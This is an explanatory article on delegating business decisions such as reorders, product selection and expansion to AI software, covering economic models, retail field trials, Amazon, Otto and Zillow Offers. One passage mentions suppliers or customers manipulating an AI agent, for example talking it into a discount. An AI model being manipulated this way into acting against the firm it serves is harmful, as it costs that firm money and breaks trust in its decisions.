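# Delegating business decisions such as product selection and expansion to AI software

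## Which business decisions are delegated, and the case for and against

A business that sells things must decide what to offer, how much stock to hold, where to trade and how many people to employ. Managers have traditionally made these decisions using figures supplied by computers. But retailers have long let programs place routine orders, and in 2025 and 2026 a few firms put AI agents in charge of whole small businesses. An agent here is a language model (an AI system that has learned from text and can write, reason and choose actions) with tools, memory and a goal, so that it can act over many steps.

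Delegation here means giving software the authority to make a decision that takes effect unless a person stops it. A firm that lets even a crude formula send orders to its supplier automatically has delegated a decision, while a buyer who consults an excellent forecast but chooses the order herself has not. The firm has handed over a decision right, which is the authority under law or company rules to make a given decision.

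The decisions include adding products to or dropping them from the assortment (the set of products a seller chooses to offer), ordering stock, opening or closing sites, entering markets, and hiring or cutting staff. All are important to the firm, but they differ widely in how often they arise and how soon the firm can judge the result. A supermarket chain with, say, 20,000 products in 500 stores has ten million shelf positions to keep filled, and it learns within days whether an order was wrong. The same chain may open ten stores a year and need three years to find out whether any of them was a mistake. It may enter a new country only once in a chief executive's career. Staffing is harder to classify because it covers both routine weekly rotas and exceptional decisions such as redundancies, and the employees affected can object, resign or sue.

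### Four degrees of delegation

Software can have different degrees of authority over a decision such as reordering coffee. It can give advice, proposing forty cases but leaving a planner to place the order. It can set a default, so that the order for forty cases goes through at midnight unless the planner enters an override, which replaces the software's decision with her own. It can act within approval limits, placing orders under $5,000 on its own and waiting for a person to approve larger ones. Or it can act without review, so that nobody checks the order before it is placed, though people may read the records later or switch the system off.

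Engineers drew up scales of this kind long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, has five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver is much like a manager who has set approval limits. An observer can read activity logs but can intervene only by using an emergency off switch. The edition published by the Knight First Amendment Institute treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. That seems right for business software too, since a firm can limit a very capable system to giving advice and let a crude one operate freely in a warehouse.

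The division of decisions between AI and people also changes over time. The consultancy Deloitte reports that the software company Atlassian regularly reviews which decisions AI should handle and which need a person.

Advice is not delegation under the strict definition, because a person still has to act. But Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless approvals". These complicate the definition, because a manager who approves everything still has the right to decide but no longer controls the decision.

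### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997) analysed that situation for human subordinates in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In their model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and proposes one. The boss can investigate too, and succeeds with probability E. If she succeeds, she picks her own favourite project, which is worth B to her. If she fails, she approves the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and his favourite still has some value to her. That value is αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his choice serves her. If he finds his favourite with probability e, her expected return is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of her own effort.

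A busy boss with E at 0.1 therefore signs every proposal and decides about a tenth of them. Put software in the subordinate's place and the right to override means little unless somebody has time to look. (How merchants use that right in practice is a matter for the retail evidence in the next section.)

Aghion and Tirole see benefits in this loss of control. A subordinate whose boss will not overrule him has more reason to find good projects. The boss's attention is also scarce, and ordinary measures of return don't account for it, so she should focus on the decisions that matter most. They observe that firms often leave manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment to divisions, while headquarters keeps long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions. By that pattern, companies should let software handle reorders long before they let it decide whether to open new stores.

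They also describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the boss can stop the project afterwards at a cost. The boss steps in only when letting it continue would lose more than stopping it would cost. A default with an override works the same way, and its value depends heavily on how much it costs to reverse a decision.

### Prediction and judgement

One influential way to divide decisions between person and machine is to separate prediction from judgement. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines prediction as using known information to generate new information, and judgement as working out what each action would be worth in each situation. In the paper's example, a bank must approve or refuse a card payment. Prediction is estimating the chance that the payment is fraudulent, and judgement is working out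 the cost of refusing an honest customer or paying a thief. In a shop, a forecast might put sales of a gluten-free flour at four bags a week, but somebody still has to decide what it is worth to keep four households who would otherwise do all their shopping elsewhere.

A critic could reply that the households' behaviour could also be predicted with enough data. That is partly true, and the three economists expect firms to study people's judgements and program the ones that recur, so the border between prediction and judgement shifts over time.

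Better prediction can lead a chain to open more stores. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, model a choice between a safe action and a risky one. Suppose a chain can leave a site alone and earn nothing, or open there and gain $1 million if the location is good and lose $1.5 million if it is bad, with even odds. Opening would lose $250,000 on average, so without a forecast the chain stays out. Now suppose a forecast reveals whether the location is good 60% of the time and gives no information otherwise. The chain then opens only at the 30% of sites it learns are good, for an average gain of $300,000 per site considered. The economists note that better prediction can also make results more variable.

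Good forecasts also change which human skills are worth paying for, because they make a firm readier to act. A firm that used to do nothing by default, and so needed people to spot hidden opportunities, now needs people to spot hidden costs, such as roadworks due outside a new shop next spring.

The 2019 paper argues that automation suits common situations and may also suit very rare ones, while people are most useful in between. People know the best response to common situations and can program it. Very rare situations may be too hard to predict for anyone to improve on a standard response, which a machine can apply as well as a person. This contradicts the usual intuition that rare decisions belong to humans, but it assumes that payoffs are the same in every situation. The argument therefore does not cover a decision such as opening a store, which is rare and has much higher stakes than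 a coffee order.

Language models also complicate the scheme. In 2018 Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote that judgement was, for the moment, uniquely human. An agent told to run a shop at a profit now weighs up the four households itself, well or badly. The owner must still either state what outcomes are worth or let the software guess. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), by the same three economists, is more guarded. It treats AI tools as substitutes for skill in carrying out work, and these tools may or may not complement judgement, depending on the tool.

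### Why a better AI may weaken a person's effort

So far the person's ability has been fixed. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) drop that assumption in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model so that an owner must give the final say to either a manager or an AI. The manager then chooses how hard to investigate. The one without the final say reports its findings, and the other picks a project. The AI finds the owner's best project with probability E at no extra cost. The manager finds his own favourite with probability e, and he dislikes effort.

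If the AI has the final say, the manager's findings count only when the AI has found nothing, so his reward for looking is proportional to 1 − E, where E is the probability that the AI finds something. If the manager has the final say, his reward is proportional to 1 − Eβ, where β is the value to him of the AI's choice as a fraction of the value of his own. Since β is never more than 1, he works at least as hard when he has the final say. In both cases a better AI makes him work less, which Athey and colleagues call the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

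The effect can be large enough to leave the owner worse off. Under the simplest effort cost in the paper, the manager's effort when the AI is in charge is exactly 1 − E, where E is the AI's chance of finding the best project. If the owner's favourite project is worth B to her and the manager's favourite is worth 90% as much (α = 0.9), she gets 0.90B with no AI. With an AI that succeeds 80% of the time, she gets about 0.84B. Of this, 0.80B comes from the AI's successes and 0.036B (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9B) from the manager's occasional help. The AI has to succeed about 89% of the time for her to do as well as she did without it.

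This result shows what can happen, but not how often. The chosen effort cost makes an unaided manager diligent enough to always find his project, and few owners have a manager like that. Except in an extension where the AI is sometimes biased, the model also assumes that an AI that has found the facts will pick what the owner wants, which is a strong assumption for agents that negotiate and improvise.

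If E is at least as high as α, the owner should give the AI the final say, because the manager's tastes are too far from hers to be worth accommodating. If E is lower than α, her best choice depends on how sharply the manager's effort responds. Sometimes she does best with a deliberately less reliable AI that keeps him alert, or with one whose choices he dislikes so much that he works to prevent them.

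*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident about their own information. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction added almost no further benefit. If the finding carries over to retail and expansion, a firm would do better to divide decisions between the AI and a manager in this way than to have the manager glance at all of them.

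### Claims that evidence could settle

Arguments about delegation tend to stay general, and general arguments are hard to lose. It helps to say what would count against each.

One argument for delegation is that a firm whose software reorders or drops a product within hours will lose fewer sales and carry less dead stock than a similar firm whose managers decide at weekly meetings. The argument fails if the faster firm earns no more. Another argument is that software treats similar cases alike where two managers would differ. A firm can test this by giving the system the same facts many times and comparing the answers, which may vary if the system is a language model rather than a fixed formula.

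The best argument for delegation seems to be that software can consider decisions that people don't have time for. No chain can afford to pay people to think about ten million shelf positions, so without software these decisions often get no thought at all. If this argument is right, the gains from delegation should be concentrated in the products and branches that managers had neglected. Gains found mainly where good managers were already paying attention would need another explanation.

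Advocates can also argue that delegating to AI would curb empire-building, since managers may enjoy running a bigger business. In Aghion and Tirole's model, private benefits like this one make a subordinate's preferences differ from the boss's. Athey and colleagues add that an AI need not be risk-averse and does not tire of searching. Firms that delegate to AI should therefore open fewer unprofitable sites and close failing ones sooner. The argument fails if the software favors expansion as much as managers do, as it might if its designers had rewarded it for sales volume.

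One argument against delegation is that software can learn very little from ten store openings a year. If so, software should do worse relative to people as decisions become rarer. People have the same ten openings to learn from, so a poor record for the software proves nothing unless people do better. The same goes for distribution shift, a change in conditions that makes past data a poor guide to present decisions. Everyone does worse when a market changes, so the objection holds only if software does worse than managers who faced the same change.

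The goal given to an AI may also omit something that matters. Athey and colleagues name the difficulty of giving an AI the "correct" objective as one of the main drawbacks of AI decision-makers. Software set to maximise profit per metre of shelf will drop the gluten-free flour. A sign of this problem is that the target improves while something else the owner cares about, such as returning customers or staff turnover, gets worse.

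A separate worry is that suppliers, customers and employees can learn how a system responds and manipulate it. One form of manipulation is adverse selection, in which the firm loses money because better-informed sellers accept mainly the offers that are too high. Another is talking an agent into a discount. A firm can test for this problem by measuring whether outsiders get better terms from software than they would from an employee in the same job.

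The last objection is that nobody is answerable for the software's decisions. Directors owe their company a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty, and company law limits how much of their work they can delegate. The factual part of the objection can be tested by checking whether, after a bad decision, the firm can name a person who had the information, time and power to stop it. Conventional firms where managers approve proposals without scrutiny might also do poorly on this test.

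### A reorder and a store opening

A small calculation, with invented figures, shows why one firm could sensibly delegate one decision and keep another.

| Decision | Who decides | Cost of an error | Error rate | Cost of time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder | Person | $20 | 10% | $5 | $7.00 |
| Reorder | Software | $20 | 12% | – | $2.40 |
| Store opening | Person | $2 million | 30% | $50,000 | $650,000 |
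| Store opening | Software | $2 million | 35% | – | $700,000 |

The software makes more errors than the person on both the reorder and the store opening. It is still much cheaper for the reorder, because its extra errors cost 40 cents and the person's time costs $5. The software could be wrong on 35% of reorders before the person became the cheaper choice. For the store opening, the person is cheaper, because the software's extra errors cost $100,000, twice the cost of the person's time.

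The second result is fragile. If the software's error rate fell from 35% to 32.5%, people and software would do equally well. To tell a 30% error rate from a 35% one by the usual statistical standards, a firm would need roughly 1,400 openings decided by people and as many decided by software. No chain has that many, so a lack of data limits the firm's choice between people and software as much as it limits the software's own decisions.

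Making a decision easier to reverse can change whether a firm should delegate it. Suppose the lease has a break clause that cuts the cost of a wrong opening to $400,000. Having the person decide now costs $170,000 and having the software decide costs $140,000, so the firm should delegate, even though neither has become better at choosing sites. A firm that wants to delegate expansion might therefore start by negotiating break clauses into its leases.

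The table also leaves out errors that happen together. At 10,000 reorders a day, a 12% error rate costs $24,000 a day if the mistakes are scattered. If the software instead got every order right on most days and every order wrong on 12% of them, the average error rate would be the same, but a bad day would cost $200,000, and probably much more, since 10,000 wrong orders at once would empty the shelves or overfill the warehouse. A hundred copies of one program can all make the same mistake on the same night, which a hundred human buyers seldom do.

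It also matters whether the person's errors are correlated with the software's. If their errors at the store opening are independent, both are wrong in 10.5% of cases and they disagree in 44%. If the firm spends $100,000 to settle each disagreement correctly, its expected cost, including the person's time, falls to $304,000, less than half of what either costs alone. But if the person succumbs to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and simply agrees with the software, the firm pays for the software's errors and the person's time. That totals $750,000, which is worse than every row in the table. Athey and colleagues' argument about effort is a reason not to assume that independent errors are the normal case.

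### How far firms have gone

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share was unchanged at 22%.

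The survey defines agents broadly, as systems that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow in the real world, so an agent that sorts helpdesk tickets counts. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary of the survey, puts scaled use at 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. It is 9% or lower in every other function, including supply chain and inventory management as well as strategy and corporate finance, where most of the decisions discussed here belong. Respondents in consumer goods and retail reported agent use most often in marketing and sales. The adoption figures also don't separate agents that advise from agents that act without review.

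The financial results are modest. Only 37% of respondents attributed any effect on operating profit to AI, about the same share as the year before, and about 6% credited it with at least 5% of operating profit and called its impact significant. Half said AI helped them make better decisions, which is evidence about its use as an adviser. These self-reports cover every use of AI, so they neither support nor refute the case for delegating a stock order.

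People seem willing to give AI agents more independence in at least one field, programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, found that the company's programming agent was working alone for longer stretches. Code is easier to test and undo than a lease, so the finding may not apply to business decisions such as expansion.

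Some advocates expect delegation to spread quickly to the rest of the firm. In *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company*, Masad (2026) predicts that every Fortune 500 company will be "self-driving" by the end of 2030. He is chief executive of Replit, which sells software-building agents, and the post announces a product for businesses. Such forecasts deserve scepticism, because 32% of respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Even Masad's self-driving company keeps people in charge of goals, judgement and accountability, and its agents must ask for approval to exceed set limits. His main figure, a near tripling of code output by Replit's engineers in the first half of 2026, has no bearing on whether software can choose a product line or a site.

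## Retail stocking software and the merchants who override it

Retailers let software order stock well before language-model agents existed, so retail has a long record of programs authorized to buy stock and employees who can overrule them. The programs are mostly conventional and feed a statistical forecast into a fixed formula. They are also unusually easy to test, because a chain with thousands of products and stores can follow the software in some stores and its merchants (the employees who choose and buy its products) in others.

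### Forecasts, orders and shelf space

The program first forecasts demand from past sales, prices, the season, the weather and other data the retailer records. A useful forecast gives a probability for each possible level of sales, because the right amount to order depends on how wrong the best guess might be.

A formula then turns the forecast into an order. The classic one is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a product costs $4, sells for $10 and fetches $1 if it is left over. A missed sale costs the shop $6 in lost profit, and an unsold unit costs it $3. Ordering one more unit is worthwhile as long as $6 times the chance of selling it exceeds $3 times the chance of being left with it. The two amounts are equal when the chance of selling it is one in three, so the shop should order enough to meet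 all demand with probability 6/(6 + 3), or two-thirds.

If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, the rule sets the order at 113 units, for an expected profit of about $502. Ordering the average, 100 units, would earn about $492. The rule therefore adds only about $10, whereas a forecast with half the standard deviation would add another $49. A merchant who knows something that improves the forecast can thus add much more profit than a better formula would.

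The same reasoning can tell a shop not to stock something at all. At these costs, even a single unit is worth holding only if the chance that anybody will ask for it is better than one in three. (Goods that keep can wait for a later buyer, so for them the cost of an unsold unit is mainly the money and space it ties up.)

Because shelf space is limited, the software also ranks products by annual profit per metre of shelf. A product that earns $200 a year from 20 cm, or $1,000 a metre, ranks above one that earns $300 from 60 cm, or $500 a metre. A careful ranking includes only the profit the shop would lose by dropping the product. If a motor oil earns $200 a year but 70% of its buyers would switch to the neighbouring brand at the same margin, dropping it costs the shop only $60 a year. Dropping the gluten-free flour in the earlier example could cost the shop more than the flour's own profit,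 because its few buyers might take the rest of their shopping elsewhere.

### A trial of merchants' vetoes

Car parts are hard to stock. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), there are hundreds of car models on American roads, each with about 30,000 parts, and most parts fit only one model. A typical part sells so slowly that the industry turns over its stock about once a year, but a driver with a broken car won't wait for a back order.

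An American auto parts retailer built a tool that used local car registrations, weather and product histories to forecast demand for each part at each store, and flagged poor sellers for removal. Its merchants rejected more than half of the flags. To find out whether the merchants had good reasons, the retailer ran an experiment with the help of Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, who reported it in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020).

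The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 parts. About 4,400 of these had been flagged in at least 30 stores, enough for the main comparison. For each of these parts, the company followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15% or so of the stores and let the merchant's decision stand in the rest. Random assignment was needed because merchants don't save parts at random, so comparing the parts they kept with the parts they let go would confuse the value of their judgement with the quality of the parts.

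On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. This loss applies to the flagged parts, not to the profits of whole stores, because a single store could follow the tool for one part and the merchant for another. The university's article instead describes it as a difference between stores.

Although overrides lowered profitability on average, they raised it by more than 23% for products in their growth stage, meaning those still new to the market. The losses came from mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority. The evidence for the growth-stage gain is stronger than the evidence for the average loss. The gain was significant at the 1% level in all of the study's robustness checks, while the average loss was significant only at the 10% level in most of them.

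George Mason University reports that the explanation is private information. A new part has no sales history for the software to learn from, and while a car is under warranty, dealerships do the repairs and buy the parts from their original manufacturers. The retailer's records show little of this early demand, but the manufacturers see it, and some of them also supply the retailer. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers exchange such information all the time. A merchant can learn from a supplier over a drink that dealers keep replacing a certain pump, two years before those cars reach independent garages.

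### When merchants correct the forecast

Kesavan and Kushwaha later ran an experiment with Steele that had the opposite average result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a spare-parts chain where merchants could change the demand forecast used by an inventory algorithm. The merchants' adjustments raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with automation alone.

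The trial covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Its appendix shows how a merchant's adjustment can help or harm the forecast. If the software's forecast error is ε and the merchant's adjustment is η, the variance of the error after the adjustment is var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η). The adjustment adds noise, var(η), so it improves the forecast only if it offsets enough of the software's error, which requires cov(ε, η) to be below −½var(η). Even a merchant with real private information can therefore make the forecast worse if the adjustment adds too much noise.

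These merchants passed the test. Their adjustments added 2,361 to the variance, but twice the covariance of −2,065 took away 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,768. The merchants barely changed the average forecast, so most of the benefit came from adjusting the forecasts for particular products in the right direction.

Merchants' adjustments again made the most difference for new products. When merchants could adjust the forecasts, the mean squared error fell from 5.98 to 2.35 for growth products but hardly changed for established ones (2.26 against 2.25). Merchants also added more profit on products from large suppliers, which fits the explanation based on supplier contacts, though the corresponding difference in forecast accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

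But only 521 of the products were in their growth stage, and merchants also earned the chain more on established products with high margins. When products are ranked by their gross margin from the year before, the top 10% accounted for 66% of the total gain from adjustments and the top 30% for 107%, so adjustments to the remaining 70% reduced profit on balance. Yet among established products, merchants overrode the forecast for 79% of those with low margins, almost as many as the 82% of those with high margins. The chain could have earned slightly more by having merchants review only the top 30% of products.

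Overrides lost money in the 2020 trial but made money in the later one. The most likely reason seems to be that merchants overrode different parts of the process. In the 2020 trial, a merchant vetoed the final decision. In the later trial, she changed an input and the algorithm still calculated how much stock to hold, so it could use her knowledge of demand without her having to do the newsvendor calculation herself. However, the trials also differed in their tools and products, and neither compared the two kinds of override directly.

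Some overrides have little to do with knowledge of demand. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a 2022 field experiment, found that store managers delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. Pressure from others can also lead managers to override the software. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a study of a car-parts retailer by Jen Choi and three other accounting scholars. The retailer could choose from nearly half a million parts, but its average store had room for about 25,000. In the product category studied, managers overrode the stocking model about 48% of the time. Roughly four in five of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistaken.

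Some of the stores belonged to independent owners. The managers said these owners seemed more careful with cash and regarded the model as a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model, they removed a recommended product 7% of the time for company-owned stores and 37% of the time for independent stores, where they often turned down a product that would probably have sold. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the managers had real authority and used part of it to keep the store owners happy. A firm could deal with this by changing the incentives, for instance by letting independent stores stock parts on consignment.

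### Amazon takes its buyers' hands off the wheel

Amazon instead made overrides progressively harder. Its vendor managers used to decide how much of a brand's product each warehouse should hold, when it should arrive and what Amazon would pay. In 2012 senior managers began to ask whether people needed to do this work, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*.

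Ralf Herbrich, who joined that year to direct machine learning, found that textbook methods could handle 100 or 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, and the methods failed on the many that sold only occasionally. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the result with what employees had achieved. This kind of test is useful but imperfect because sales records leave out customers who wanted an item that was out of stock.

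At first Amazon's software only advised vendor managers, showing forecasts in their ordering tools. In 2015 the programme took the name "Hands off the Wheel", and the software's orders became the default. Managers could still override them easily at first. If a brand told Amazon about a coming advertising campaign, a manager could raise the order, as former employees recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018). Later, anyone who overrode the software had to justify it. Senior managers set targets for the share of actions completed without human involvement, and some interventions needed a category manager's approval, a reversal of the usual arrangement in which software needs a person's approval.

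Former employees said the machines had proved precise, and Elaine Kwon, a former vendor manager, called the software "a better model". But Amazon has published no experiment like the ones on car parts. A fall in overrides is weak evidence for the software if staff have a target to meet and must justify each override in writing. The advertising campaign is also the kind of private information that made car-parts merchants valuable.

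In TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, a second excerpt from the book, Herbrich says that vendor managers moved from choosing quantities to checking the inputs behind them. Amazon's system once failed to produce forecasts for some basic fashion items, including white socks. Herbrich noticed the problem because he knew that white socks should be easy to forecast. He ordered a review, which found 58,000 colour categories in the data, many of them misspellings. The forecasts returned once the team had standardised the colours.

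### Otto's automatic orders

Otto, a large German online retailer, took longer to make the change. According to Rigby in the trade publication InternetRetailing, Otto began using its system in 2006 to forecast sales of goods it sourced itself. It later extended the system to pricing and automatic ordering, and then to goods supplied by other companies. Mathias Stüben, an Otto manager, said the hard part in 2006 was getting buyers to rely on the data over their own instincts.

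By 2017 Otto's system was buying about 200,000 items a month from other brands with no human intervention, according to BusinessMirror's *One German Company's Gamble on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a reprint from *The Economist*. The system drew on about 3 billion past transactions and 200 variables. Surplus stock fell by a fifth, and customers returned over 2 million fewer items a year, partly because goods that arrived quickly were more likely to please them. These before-and-after figures have no comparison group, so other changes at Otto may have contributed to the declines.

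According to Rigby, Otto counts a forecast as accurate if it sells out of the items within 30 days, which happens 90% of the time. This is the best-known figure about the system, and it is easy to misread in BusinessMirror's report that the system predicts what will sell within 30 days "with 90 percent accuracy". A buyer who orders too little would also sell out often, so the figure doesn't show on its own that the forecasts are good. The shop in the newsvendor example should sell out only one time in three, because missing a sale costs it twice as much as keeping a leftover.

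Otto can order more cautiously than that shop. If the software orders too little, a customer can still buy the product and wait up to a week for it, so Otto risks a slow delivery and perhaps a return, but doesn't always lose the sale. This makes ordering a fairly low-risk decision to delegate. Otto also places too many automatic orders for anyone to check by hand. The British supermarket chain Morrisons, which adopted the same supplier's technology for 26,000 product lines in 491 stores, was automating 13 million ordering decisions a day. Its chief executive credited the system with reducing gaps on the shelves by up to 30%.

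### What retailers delegate in 2025 and 2026

The newer systems mostly use language models, and mostly to advise merchants. Walmart (2025) introduced an assistant called Wally that saves its merchants from running and combining reports. A bread merchant can ask it how shoppers are responding to high-protein foods and get an analysis of sales by region, channel and product. The merchant still decides what to buy, but Retail Insight Network reports that Walmart aims to let Wally operate independently within set parameters. In May 2025 the company was still "exploring" agentic systems for merchandise planning.

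Walmart gives software a larger role in moving goods than in choosing them. Its later *Technology* account still describes the merchants' tools as automating data entry and analysis, but describes agents in the supply chain as "deciding where inventory lives". It does not specify how many of those placements a person reviews. Putting stock in the wrong warehouse is also cheaper to correct than buying the wrong product.

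Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) gives a wider view, though much of its information comes from companies selling the software. Target has a platform that analyses trends for its own brands. Otto, despite its experience with automatic orders, is a client of Zenline AI, whose software finds gaps in an assortment and sends recommendations to a planner, who "stays in charge". Guitar Center still uses ordinary purchase orders but hopes AI will improve several decisions. At a trade show in January 2026, the chairman of Dick's Sporting Goods described AI as more of a productivity tool than a replacement for staff, according to TechTarget's *Vendors hawk everything AI; retailers take measured approach* (2026). The head of BJ's Wholesale Club said his company was using it to plan store replenishment.

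Retailers come closer to full delegation when they negotiate with suppliers. Duvo.ai, whose clients include the British health-food chain Holland & Barrett, estimates a fair price range for each product from the costs of materials, labour and transport. Its software then accepts or rejects the supplier's proposed price on the retailer's behalf, and calls in a person if the supplier gets angry or rejects too many offers. Duvo's chief executive points out that retailers don't have enough people to spend an hour researching every product. Pactum, another software company, claims that its bots have extended payment terms with thousands of Walmart's suppliers.

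Reorders and small negotiations are the decisions that clearly take effect without review, while people still approve most changes to the assortment. Aghion and Tirole's reasoning implies that a firm would delegate these decisions in roughly that order. Researchers have so far studied whether a language-model agent can order stock better than an ordinary inventory formula mainly in simulated businesses.

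### Do bad overrides mean the people should go?

Researchers found that merchants' overrides cut profit by 5.77%. The evidence supports removing merchants' power to override the software for mature, low-margin products. For other products, the conclusion depends heavily on which cases the researchers studied.

The 2020 trial tested only parts that the tool had flagged for removal, so it provides no evidence about products that the tool wrongly left alone or new ones that a merchant might have proposed. The average effect of overrides also depends on the mix of products. Suppose overrides raise profit by 23% on new products and lower it by 7% on the rest (the 7% is invented). Overrides would then raise total profit if new products accounted for more than about 23% of it. Few car-parts stores come near that share, but a fashion chain that replaces much of its range every season might.

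Algorithms price most products at Zalando, the online fashion retailer, and managers can override them. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* reports two experiments that Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran there on more than 700,000 products. In the first, the company blocked only those overrides that a forecast had marked as likely to perform poorly, and profits rose significantly. This is good evidence for screening overrides but little evidence about abolishing them, since the experiment had picked out the ones most likely to fail.

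Firms could also prevent some bad overrides. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, studied managers at the fashion chain Zara who received price recommendations during sales. The managers overrode the recommendations more often when they had too many to check, according to a summary by IESE Business School. When Zara gave them clearer feedback on the revenue their choices had earned, those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. Some losses that firms blame on human judgement may therefore come from asking people to review too many decisions.

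Private information is a stronger reason to keep merchants, but that advantage may not last. Suppliers could send retailers data on early demand directly, and Guitar Center already hopes for a richer exchange of data with its vendors. If the software receives the information that merchants used to hear informally, their advantage will shrink. Until then, merchants can add what they know by correcting the forecast. *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, which studied pricing between businesses, also supports combining people and software. In its field experiment and simulations, an algorithm and a salesperson together could earn more than either did separately.

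People can also catch obvious mistakes that formulas miss. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall a textbook that automatic pricing pushed to $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny, costing many small sellers up to £100,000.

The effect on merchants' skills is the hardest part to judge, because none of these studies measured it. The trials compared software with merchants who still did the job every day, had current supplier contacts and remembered their recent mistakes, so the results don't show how well the same people would do after five years of watching software decide. Amazon says it automated tasks to free people to build new products, and many vendor managers did move to such jobs. One former employee told Kantrowitz that some product categories had gone from 12 people to three in two years. Those who stayed had less practice at buying, and suppliers who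 now negotiate through a portal have less reason to share information with them.

If a retailer removes its merchants, its software may look better every year partly because nobody is left who could outperform it. To guard against this, the retailer could let merchants keep deciding for a random sample of products, weighted toward new and high-margin ones, and compare the profits with those from products the software handles. The merchants would stay in practice, and the retailer would learn when their advice was no longer worth the cost.

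## Zillow Offers: buying and expanding on a price forecast

From 2018 to 2021, the American property website Zillow used software to price houses, which it bought from their owners, renovated and resold. It had to finance every empty house and could lose tens of thousands of dollars on a single sale. It announced the end of the business, Zillow Offers, in November 2021. Court filings describe managers who had raised the algorithm's prices, although the failure is often told as a warning against trusting an algorithm with a company's money.

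### How Zillow bought homes

Before 2018, people knew Zillow mainly for the Zestimate, a computer estimate of a home's market value. In April of that year, it began using its pricing models to make cash offers for homes. Companies that do this are called instant buyers, or iBuyers. An owner who accepts an offer avoids a long sale and the risk that a buyer will pull out, and the company hopes to resell the house at a small profit.

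Each offer depended on the software's estimates of the house's current value and its sale price three to six months later, after repairs. Specialist analysts also contributed to the prices, according to *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington that summarises investors' allegations against the company. In February 2021 Zillow announced that algorithms would generate its initial offers to some owners, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*.

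Executives decided how fast to grow. Richard Barton, the chief executive, set a five-year goal of $20 billion in revenue from buying and selling 5,000 homes a month. Zillow put scale ahead of large profits on each home, according to Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its request for a Supreme Court hearing in the investors' lawsuit. It wanted to be a market maker (a dealer that always stands ready to buy and sell) and thought higher margins would drive customers away. The thin margins left Zillow little room for pricing errors.

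### The collapse in 2021

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, adding more than 6,600 to its stock, according to company results reported by Michigan Public (2021). Its borrowings, which had previously gone mostly toward buying homes, rose from $987 million to $2.67 billion that quarter, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Revenue alone made the business look very successful, since Zillow Group (2021) reported $1.17 billion from Zillow Offers, up from $186 million a year earlier.

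On 17 October Bloomberg reported that Zillow would stop buying homes for the rest of the year. Zillow confirmed the pause the next day and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later KeyBanc, an investment bank, found that 66% of the homes Zillow had for sale were listed for less than it had paid. The company was also trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each.

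On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut a quarter of its workforce. Michigan Public reported a workforce of more than 6,400 and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported roughly 8,000, so the cut would mean about 1,600 to 2,000 job losses.

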